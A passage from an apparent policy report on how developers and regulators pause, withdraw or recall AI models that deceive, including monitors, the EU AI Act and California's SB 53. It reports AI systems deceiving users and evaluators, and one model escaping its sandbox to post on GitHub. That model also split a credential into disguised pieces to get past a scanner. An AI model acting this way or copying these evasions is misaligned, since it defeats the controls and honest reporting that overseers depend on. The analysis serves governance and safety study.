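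The two faults are worse together, because a user who wants to know whether a model exceeded its authority will often start with the model's own report. They would also do the most damage in tasks handled without human help, and *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that handling such tasks was to be the model's main improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

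None of this shows that GPT-6.1 Astra was scheming, which would require a hidden aim. OpenAI acted on the model's conduct, as Google had acted on Entrust's. But OpenAI's explanation relied on a comparison with GPT-6 Astra, and such a comparison can only show that a new model is worse than the last one. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, although only Mythos 5 did worse than it in AISI's October comparison.

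Jain explained the decision in public, but under OpenAI's rules others have the final say. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees them. Deception does not fit easily into this policy. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety document for the models that followed, tracks dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI's leaders therefore seem to have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra at their own discretion, which would also have let them release it.

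OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after it confirmed the cancellation. The system card, published the same day, has a section on internal deployment and a page headed "Blocker Deception". Customers could read OpenAI's safety evidence once the model was on sale, whereas Mozilla had required WoSign to pass outside audits before readmitting it.

The price comparison in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) shows that by then OpenAI was also selling GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model with the same version number as the cancelled one. A customer choosing GPT-6.1 Sol would have wanted to know whether OpenAI had looked for the same deception in it, although a shared version number does not prove that two models share a fault.

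### Pausing and restoring a model inside the company

Cancelling a release does not stop a developer's own staff from using the model. Jain said OpenAI wanted its development to be safe inside the company as well as for users, but this does not establish whether employees kept using GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had stopped internal use of another model earlier in the year and described the case in July in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

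That model could work alone for very long periods. In one internal evaluation, it was told to post its results only to a company messaging channel. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model for using an access credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. It openly explained that it did this to get past the scanner.

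OpenAI paused internal access and made several changes before restoring it:

- It wrote new tests based on the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, since each step might look acceptable by itself, and can pause the work and alert the user.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

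To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a few situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks.

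OpenAI tested the monitor on past misconduct and returned the model to limited use, which are sensible steps for readmission. But OpenAI itself set the conditions, decided how serious the remaining failures were, and approved the model's return. The account also came out several weeks after access resumed, too late for outsiders to object.

In a later, more serious incident, an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to outside systems during internal cybersecurity testing, and news reports linked it to a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI tightened its controls and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging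 Face breach* that the new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. The company also began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. In September it disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally, according to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.

On the day it confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper proposes that developers should have to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI's aspiration is for this documentation to amount to a safety case, the kind of structured, evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power. The rule would apply well before release, when a dangerous model may already be in use inside the company.

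### Employees' doubts about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

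The sources were particularly worried about concealment. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for bypassing a safeguard when doing so earns a higher score. Developers have tried to catch this by reading the reasoning that models write, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors. AISI's inquiry into Mythos 5 depended on being able to read the model's reasoning. If the sources are right, investigators will have less of that evidence for the models that most need investigating.

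The sources are anonymous, so it is hard to tell how widely their colleagues share these views. OpenAI's disclosures support the part about containment, since they describe internal models getting past their restrictions.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

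Both companies have also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The certificate system differs here, because a CA that browsers reject can do little harm to their users. An AI model that a developer declines to sell may still write the developer's code, run its experiments and have access to its computers. If it deceives the developer, it may even be more dangerous than a model on sale, because it could tamper with the training or testing of its successors.

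Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety. A statement that a company "may" withhold a model does little to ease this fear, because it leaves the decision to the same executives. A published rule with set conditions for mandatory withdrawal would be more reassuring.

### What the developers' frameworks promise

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company meets Californian and EU rules. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The governance framework covers loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. It sets out three tiers, which OpenAI calls exploratory.

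| Tier | Ability to deceive |
|---|---|
| 1 | The model deceives only in narrow situations where a prompt strongly invites it |
| 2 | The model can reliably evade many kinds of test, and monitors that read its reasoning |
| 3 | Monitoring cannot reliably detect evasion of human control, or rule it out |

These tiers measure how well a model could deceive, not how often it does. A model that lied clumsily to its developer every day might stay in the first tier, while an honest model would reach the third if it were skilled enough at deception. The tiers may be useful for deciding how much monitoring a model needs, but they are a poor trigger for withdrawing a model that has already deceived someone.

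In its framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that poses an unacceptable risk until further safeguards reduce that risk enough. For a model it does deploy, it records why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could undermine that judgement. Deception in use could be one of those conditions. The framework says that response teams will investigate, contain the incident if necessary, find its cause and work on a lasting solution, but it does not say that OpenAI would withdraw the model. For models under the EU's AI law, OpenAI will also reassess the risk and update its report on the model where appropriate.

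The framework does not commit OpenAI to telling the public about an incident. OpenAI will report to the authorities if the law requires it, and will consider whether to contact anyone else. It may ask outside experts for advice, but the framework does not require their approval before OpenAI brings a model back. Mozilla has never had a fixed threshold for distrust either, but it published its evidence against WoSign and the conditions for WoSign's return.

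Anthropic once had a more definite rule. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 covered cases where a model turned out to need stronger safeguards than Anthropic could immediately provide. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy could approve temporary measures, such as blocking some answers or passing some requests to a weaker model. If those were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and offer customers a less capable one until the safeguards were ready. But the rule applied to dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, so deception alone would not have triggered it. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026 with a version that relies more on regular published reports about risk.

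Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, addressed deceptive models more directly but called its approach exploratory. It covered models that can reason well enough to undermine human control, and suggested automated monitoring of their reasoning as one response. If a model's abilities reached the framework's critical levels, a governance body inside the company had to accept a safety case before deployment. Google also aimed to inform governments if a model posed a serious, uncontrolled risk to public safety. As with OpenAI, the clearest decision point came before release.

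All three companies have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which goes further. Its signatories agree to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if its risks are unacceptable. But each company first judges its own model's risks, and the Code does not set a threshold for unacceptable deception.

### Steps short of shutting a model down

*Deployment Corrections* (2023), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, describes corrections ranging from limits on particular users to a complete shutdown. It borrows from the way cybersecurity teams respond to incidents, and divides the work into preparation, monitoring and analysis, carrying out the correction, and recovery.

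| Correction | How a developer might use it |
|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block suspicious accounts, or serve only approved customers |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of requests a customer can make |
| Restrict abilities or features | Filter answers, or remove internet access and other tools |
| Restrict uses | Bar the model from high-risk work |
| Shut down | Take the model off the market, and in the extreme case destroy it |

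Most of these measures suit a model that people are misusing. Blocking suspicious accounts would do little about a model like Mythos 5, which attacked a stranger while working for a legitimate tester. Removing its internet access would have helped much more, because it could not have reached GitHub. Barring a deceptive model from unsupervised work would also reduce the danger, and customers who check everything the model produces could still use it.

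O'Brien, Ee and Williams recommended that developers keep control of access to their models, give a dedicated team responsibility for corrections, and make sure their customer agreements allow such measures. DigiCert's dispute with Alegeus supports the last recommendation, since it arose partly from a main contract that apparently did not cover revocation. The proposal works only for models that run on computers the developer controls, because a developer cannot restrict or recall copies that others have downloaded.

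A staged approach still needs a rule for when to take each step. Otherwise a developer under commercial pressure can always choose the mildest correction. A post by Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are scheming, proposes a minimum policy. The developer would publicly disclose that it has caught the model, halt all models of similar capability, and redeploy them only with independent approval.

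Public disclosure would let customers protect themselves and let other developers check their own models. In July, OpenAI disclosed its paused model only after restoring access. OpenAI had also decided for itself when the model was safe, a weakness that independent approval would address. But the approving body would need access to the developer's records and enough expertise to recognise when the developer had merely trained a model to pass the test.

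The halt is the hardest part to justify. It is meant to cover other models that may have the same fault, which is reasonable when they come from the same training. Capability is a crude guide to which models share a fault. Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 are both advanced Anthropic models, but they were at opposite ends of AISI's comparison, and a halt based on capability could have stopped Opus 5.5 along with Mythos 5. However, a good test result is weak evidence if a model may have recognised the test, and a developer that has just found one scheming model may not know which of its others to trust. A short halt to all of them, lifted early for any that independent reviewers clear, would meet both concerns better than an indefinite one.

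### Why one caught attempt may not be enough

Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, doubted in a 2024 essay that catching an AI system in an attempt to escape would convince its developer to stop using it. Some people inside the company would see the attempt as proof of a dangerous aim. Others could reply that AI systems often do strange things, that this one might have been imitating a story, and that more training would remove the problem. They could add that a competitor with the same problem would carry on. If the model was doing much of the company's work, they would have a strong reason to believe these arguments.

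The events of 2026 partly support Shlegeris. AISI caught Mythos 5 deceiving a stranger, and Anthropic apparently left the model in use. OpenAI did cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, but it had two evaluations to go on rather than a single event, and it could sell an existing model in the meantime. Its decision is therefore weak evidence of what it would do with a model that customers already depended on.

Shlegeris's sceptics would have a point if the only evidence were one strange transcript. Replays like AISI's can often provide more, since an attack that a model repeats every time is hard to dismiss as a fluke. But replays cannot settle every disagreement about motive, and the model may remain in use while investigators run them.

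If a developer adopts a rule before any incident that a certain kind of deception triggers a pause, it can pause the model without first settling an argument about the model's motives. That argument can wait until the developer decides whether to bring the model back. The rule would sometimes stop a harmless model, and how much that matters depends on how many people rely on the model and what they can use instead.

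### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes part of the decision away from the developer. Article 93 lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with their duties, but the delay does not cover newer models such as Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

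The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, and the same distinction makes sense for models. A withdrawal prevents further supply, much as staged distrust stops new certificates. A recall also applies to systems people already have, which are returned to the provider or disabled. The Commission could therefore stop new customers from getting a deceptive model and give existing ones time to replace it before a recall, though the Act does not require that order.

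An official case could develop as follows:

1. A panel of independent scientists may alert the Commission's AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU.
2. The Commission may demand documents and information from the provider.
3. If the information is insufficient, or the Commission wants to investigate a wider risk, it may evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and may demand access to the model, including its source code.
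4. The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers adequate safeguards, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.
5. Otherwise the Commission may request safeguards, a restriction, a withdrawal or a recall.

A provider that ignores the Commission's request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act is oddly loose about the evidence needed for a withdrawal or recall. The Commission can request safeguards against a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but it can request a withdrawal or recall where this is "necessary and appropriate", with no express requirement for such a concern. General principles of EU law still require the measure to be proportionate, but the Act gives no guidance on how many deceptive acts would justify a withdrawal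 or recall.

Providers have rights of defence that no CA had against Mozilla or Google. Article 94 gives them the procedural safeguards in the EU's product-safety enforcement rules. The Commission must give exact reasons for a measure and explain how the provider can challenge it. It must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts. In an urgent case it may act first, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The provider can also challenge a binding decision in the EU's courts, which can cancel or change a fine.

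These safeguards protect only the provider. A hospital or small business that depends on the model has no equivalent right to a hearing under Article 94, although it may suffer more from a recall than the provider does.

The Act is also less useful before release. Its main duties apply to models on the EU market, and its preamble exempts some models that a company uses only internally. GPT-6.1 Astra never reached customers, so the Commission had nothing to recall, whatever OpenAI's staff did with it.

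### California's duty to report deception

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It gives the state no power to withdraw a model, but it lists deception by AI among the incidents that developers must report. A developer must inform the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering such an incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

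Deception is reportable only if the model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

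Few of the 2026 cases clearly qualify for mandatory reporting. Mythos 5 deceived an outside programmer, not Anthropic. OpenAI described GPT-6.1 Astra's deception as evaluation results, which the law excludes if the evaluations were designed to produce the deception. The OpenAI model that split up a credential defeated a control, but it openly explained what it was doing. Each case was a warning about how the model might behave with more at stake, yet a developer could argue in good faith that the law did not require a report.

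Limiting the duty in this way avoids penalising the most thorough testers, who would have the worst records if developers had to report every lie that a test provoked. But SB 53 leaves the first judgement about catastrophic risk to the developer, much as the certificate system once relied on DigiNotar to report its own breach. As a partial safeguard, the law protects employees who report serious dangers. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, so the Californian law covers unreleased models more directly than the EU's recall power does.

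The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the Office of Emergency Services is to publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. Customers of a deceptive model might therefore not hear from the state in time to stop using it. By contrast, Mozilla's public bug tracker let website owners follow the case against Entrust month by month.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI's governance framework serves this purpose, so California's attorney general could enforce a promise in it to withdraw a deceptive model. The same rule gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague, because a company that has promised only to investigate a deceptive model faces no penalty under the rule for delaying the withdrawal.

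## Claude in the US government and GPT-4o: what removing a model costs its users

Nobody has yet withdrawn a widely used AI model for deceiving people, so the best evidence of how that would affect users comes from two models removed for other reasons. In 2026 the US government moved to exclude Anthropic's Claude models after the company refused to drop two limits on their use. OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT in August 2025, brought it back within days when users protested, and retired it in February 2026. The Pentagon needed more than six months to replace Claude, although rival models were available, whereas OpenAI had once undone a faulty update to GPT-4o in about a day.

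### Where the government used Claude

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) that Claude was the first model of its kind on classified systems.

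Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it received a top-secret clearance, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. A month later it agreed to supply Claude Gov, a version for government users, to all three branches of government.

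Contractors had also built Claude into their own products or used it to make them. One was Palantir, which supplies Maven, a system the military uses to analyse intelligence and choose targets. Officials who had never signed a contract with Anthropic could therefore depend on Claude, and some may not have known it. The Dutch government similarly had no list in 2011 of which public bodies used DigiNotar's certificates.

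### The ultimatum and the ban

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in mass surveillance. A senior official told Axios that both categories had large grey areas and that the Pentagon could not negotiate over individual uses (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

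On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk or use emergency powers to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out. Hegseth then barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", as quoted in WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*.

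Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March under two laws, which A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* sets out. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the Pentagon's reasons, most of which are in a memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary there. He objected that Anthropic would not permit every lawful use of Claude and could alter the model and its safeguards. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt whether the company would keep its software running. Anthropic suggested that this episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote "kill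 switch".

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. Lin (2026), the judge in the Californian case, temporarily blocked the first designation and the wider bans on 26 March, but noted that the Pentagon could still switch suppliers by lawful means. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the second designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court gave more weight to the military's choice of AI during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses. The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude while both cases continued.

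The final rulings differed on almost every point.

| Question | Californian court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude in military systems? | It had no access to a deployed model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" AI | It shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon needs new versions |
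| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential |
| Should Anthropic have had a hearing first? | Yes, because the government had not shown any urgency | No, because it had a chance to respond afterwards |
| Was the designation lawful? | No, under the narrower law | Yes, under a broader law of 2018 |

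On the last question the rulings are compatible, because the appeals court accepted that the two laws define a supply chain risk differently. They are harder to reconcile on motive. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic straight after the ban, and that in August the government was still discussing work with the company's new model, Mythos, in sensitive areas. She thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

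The two judges in the D.C. majority held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, so it would not apply to a contractor that openly enforces limits on how a customer may use its product.

The majority's approach has an advantage for deceptive AI, because a government could exclude a dangerous model without proving a motive. But it puts open refusal in the same category as hidden sabotage. A customer who reads a restriction in a contract can plan around it or buy something else, which isn't possible when a model secretly does its work badly. A law on withdrawing deceptive models would be better if it treated open refusal and hidden sabotage separately.

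On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Going into December, Anthropic had won in California, but the Pentagon's ban remained in force under the other law.

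### How long the replacement took

Before the ban, the senior official who spoke to Axios had accepted that the Pentagon would need "an orderly replacement" if it cut ties with Anthropic. The order that followed required contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic at once but let the Pentagon keep using Claude for up to six months. When the war with Iran began the day after Trump's announcement, Maven was reportedly still running on Claude.

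In June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). The 180-day deadline passed on 2 September. Eight days later, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said that Maven, the most prominent military system, had switched months earlier, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

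In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said that Maven's users liked newer OpenAI models a lot better and found xAI's Grok far faster. Both men had reasons to present the change as painless, since Michael had argued for it and Palantir sells Maven to the Pentagon. Neither compared how accurately the old and new models did the same work.

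One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the restrictions on GenAI.mil, where staff could not build AI agents or connect the model to their email. A different model on the same platform would have had the same problem, so the comparison does not measure what the Pentagon lost by removing Claude.

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. Michael later said that, whatever the merits of the dispute, the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on only one model. Anthropic's vetting had taken 18 months, so a new supplier that started vetting in March would probably not have been ready by September.

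The ban also affected defence contractors. Capital Brief quotes an investor, Harstrick, who said that most of his firm's companies had large defence contracts and interpreted the requirements very strictly. They were already replacing Claude within days of the ban, and Reuters expected Lockheed Martin to remove it too. But in August, Lin ruled that Hegseth had no legal power to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. MeriTalk reports that she also ruled for Anthropic over final orders by eight other agencies, including the Treasury, to stop using its products. A company that had replaced Claude in March to protect its contracts could switch back, but could not recover the money it had spent on the change by doing so.

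After that ruling, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Curi (2026) described the administration as not entirely aligned on Anthropic in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*. Customers in other departments therefore had to decide whether to restore Claude while officials disagreed about the company.

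The Pentagon could tolerate the six-month phase-out because it objected to Anthropic's terms and to what the company might do in future, and because Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the move. If the Pentagon had instead caught Claude falsifying intelligence summaries, it could hardly have left the model in Maven while testing alternatives. It would have had to choose, in wartime, between using a system it knew to be unreliable and working with fewer tools.

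### GPT-4o: one quick reversal and one slow removal

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and users soon posted examples. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version the next day. The full reversal took about 24 hours, mainly because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults.

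OpenAI later wrote that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off before release. The company released it anyway because its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. It had no test for flattery at the time. The reversal was easy for customers because they already knew the older version and needed no new arrangements. A developer can use the same remedy only if the older version does not share the fault, which is doubtful when deception comes from training that both versions shared.

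OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, when the service had about 700 million weekly users. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface (API), which lets other software call a model. ChatGPT users had no warning. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others wrote that they had lost a friend. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that paying users would get it back, and within a week all of them had it again. Altman conceded that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake, and promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

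Keeping GPT-4o also had risks. The first of several lawsuits linking the model's agreeable manner to users' suicides came later that August, and OpenAI denied responsibility. In September the company began passing some emotionally sensitive conversations to a newer model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. O'Brien, Ee and Williams had proposed this kind of restriction on use, but many of the model's admirers resented it. The people most attached to a model may be the ones it can harm most, so the strength of their protests is a poor guide to whether a developer should give way.

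OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and did so despite renewed protests. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, which would be about 800,000 people based on the 800 million weekly users it had reported in October. The percentage understates the loss for those affected, because most ChatGPT users had free accounts and could not choose GPT-4o. Business customers could keep using it in their customised versions of ChatGPT until April.

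Use had thus fallen a long way in six months, partly because OpenAI had made newer models the default and tried to give them some of GPT-4o's warmth. Browser makers phased out Entrust in a similar way, with its customers moving away as their certificates expired. Such a gradual withdrawal would be reasonable for a model with a mild fault, but a developer that has discovered serious deception cannot wait six months for users to switch.

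### Why a second supplier is not yet a backup

Companies often change models but rarely change suppliers. In a mid-2025 survey of about 150 technical leaders by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier in the previous year, and 11% had changed supplier. Most companies are therefore practised at upgrading, but this may not help them replace a faulty model, because a newer model from the same developer may have the same fault.

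There are also few suppliers to choose from. In December 2025 Menlo estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through APIs. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which it ranked first, so its ranking deserves some caution, but this bias is less likely to affect the three companies' combined share. If one of them had to withdraw its main models, much of its business would move to the other two at short notice, and they might not have enough computing power to serve everyone.

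When another investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, surveyed technology chiefs at 100 companies in 2025, 37% said they used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. The companies mostly chose different models for different jobs, such as one for writing code and another for answering customers. So a company with five suppliers may still have no tested replacement for any of them.

The same survey found that switching was becoming harder as companies gave models longer tasks. An AI agent may need pages of instructions, which staff have adjusted over months to suit one model. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to read referral letters, look up the patient's record and book an appointment. To change models, the hospital would have to rewrite the instructions and check that the new model used the booking system correctly. It would then run old letters through the new model and have staff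 compare the results, especially for urgent cases, where a model that is right more often overall might still make worse mistakes. Changing the model in a chatbot that drafts letters for someone to read would take far less work.

The hospital could do most of that work in advance by sending a small share of its referrals to a second model all year. CAs now have to rehearse mass revocation for a similar reason. Using two models would cost money, since the hospital would have to repeat its tests whenever either one changed, but the hospital would learn whether its staff could switch within a day.

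Even a well-tested second supplier might have the same problem as the first. In AISI's October comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did worse than every model except Anthropic's Mythos 5, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had a clean record. A customer leaving Mythos 5 might therefore have had to choose between GPT-6 Astra, which had a known fault, and Opus 5.5, which had perhaps behaved well only because it recognised the test.

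## AI systems that oversee other AI systems: what follows when one cannot be trusted

A developer that stops trusting an AI overseer must replace it, just as customers must replace a chatbot or coding assistant they lose. The developer has a further problem, because the overseer has already approved other systems' work and may have helped train them. Mozilla faced a small version of this problem in 2016, when it stopped accepting audits from the Ernst & Young office that had passed WoSign. An AI overseer makes far more decisions than an auditor, and people check few of them.

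### What AI overseers do

In February 2026 Anthropic described a supervisor, based on its model Claude Opus 4.5, that monitored the coding agent Claude Code inside the company. For more than 90% of employees, the supervisor examined at least 10% of the agent's code edits and commands, and it raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, discarded common kinds of false alarm and summarised the remaining flags for a researcher, who also read about 20 full transcripts a week. In the largest of four tests, which had 187 simulated cases, the supervisor caught 91% of the attacks. Anthropic had not tested the second model's filtering, even though a person would probably never see a flag that the model wrongly discarded.

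Gaps in monitoring coverage have mattered at least as much as the accuracy of the monitors. ai.rud.is (2026) notes that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk estimate in August all happened in a part of its operations where monitoring sampled only 0.2% of activity. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its monitor would have caught the activity leading to the Hugging Face breach more than a day in advance, but the monitor was not running. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most internal use of its advanced agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

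Other overseers check a model's training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and its public version, Fable 5.1, describes how Claude Opus 4.8 read samples from every step of the new model's reinforcement learning and looked for cheating, such as finding a task's answers outside the task materials. On a large group of coding tasks, cheating earned a reward in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models.

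AI models also run much of the testing before a release. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic held about 4,100 test sessions in which an investigator model invented situations and tried to draw out bad behaviour. A judge model scored the results on several dozen measures. Mythos 5 was the judge, and it shared the investigator role with a variant of itself. Anthropic published these results on 1 September, four weeks after AISI disclosed Mythos 5's attack on an outside project.

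A model that attacks strangers during a hacking exercise will not necessarily grade evaluations dishonestly. Mythos 5 apparently rated its own conduct worse than that of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, so it showed no obvious favouritism towards itself. Its habit of reasoning towards convenient conclusions is more worrying in a judge, especially because motivated reasoning was one of the measures it scored. Anthropic also acknowledged that its internal evaluations had missed the recent incidents, which outside evaluators caught.

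Finally, overseers help review safety reports. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a near-final draft of its alignment findings and access to many internal discussions, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. Mythos 5 called it "an accurate and unusually candid summary" but listed several omissions, including two incidents similar to one in the draft. Anthropic published the review and explained the omissions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also contains a review by Claude. Such a review can point out missing facts that people can then check, but they can rely on its general approval only as far as the reviewer is honest and competent.

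Most of these overseers rely on what a model writes or does. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that this kind of oversight may become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic therefore also runs monitors that translate a model's internal activity into text. In December its interpretability team said these monitors were not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

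### Do models judge other models honestly?

In February Anthropic gave two reasons for trusting the Claude models that ran and scored its tests. The main one was that people had spent dozens of hours reviewing the models' output. The other was that Opus 4.5 had consistently behaved as expected in real use, which made it unlikely to have sabotaged the tests. By September Anthropic could not say the same of Mythos 5. Experiments on AI judges provide more direct evidence, although most test for bias rather than deliberate deception.

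*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tests whether ten models judge an action more leniently when they have just taken it. The models rated an action either as a follow-up to their own work or in a new conversation, where it appeared as material from a user. The tests used coding tasks and situations where an assistant handled email or other software.

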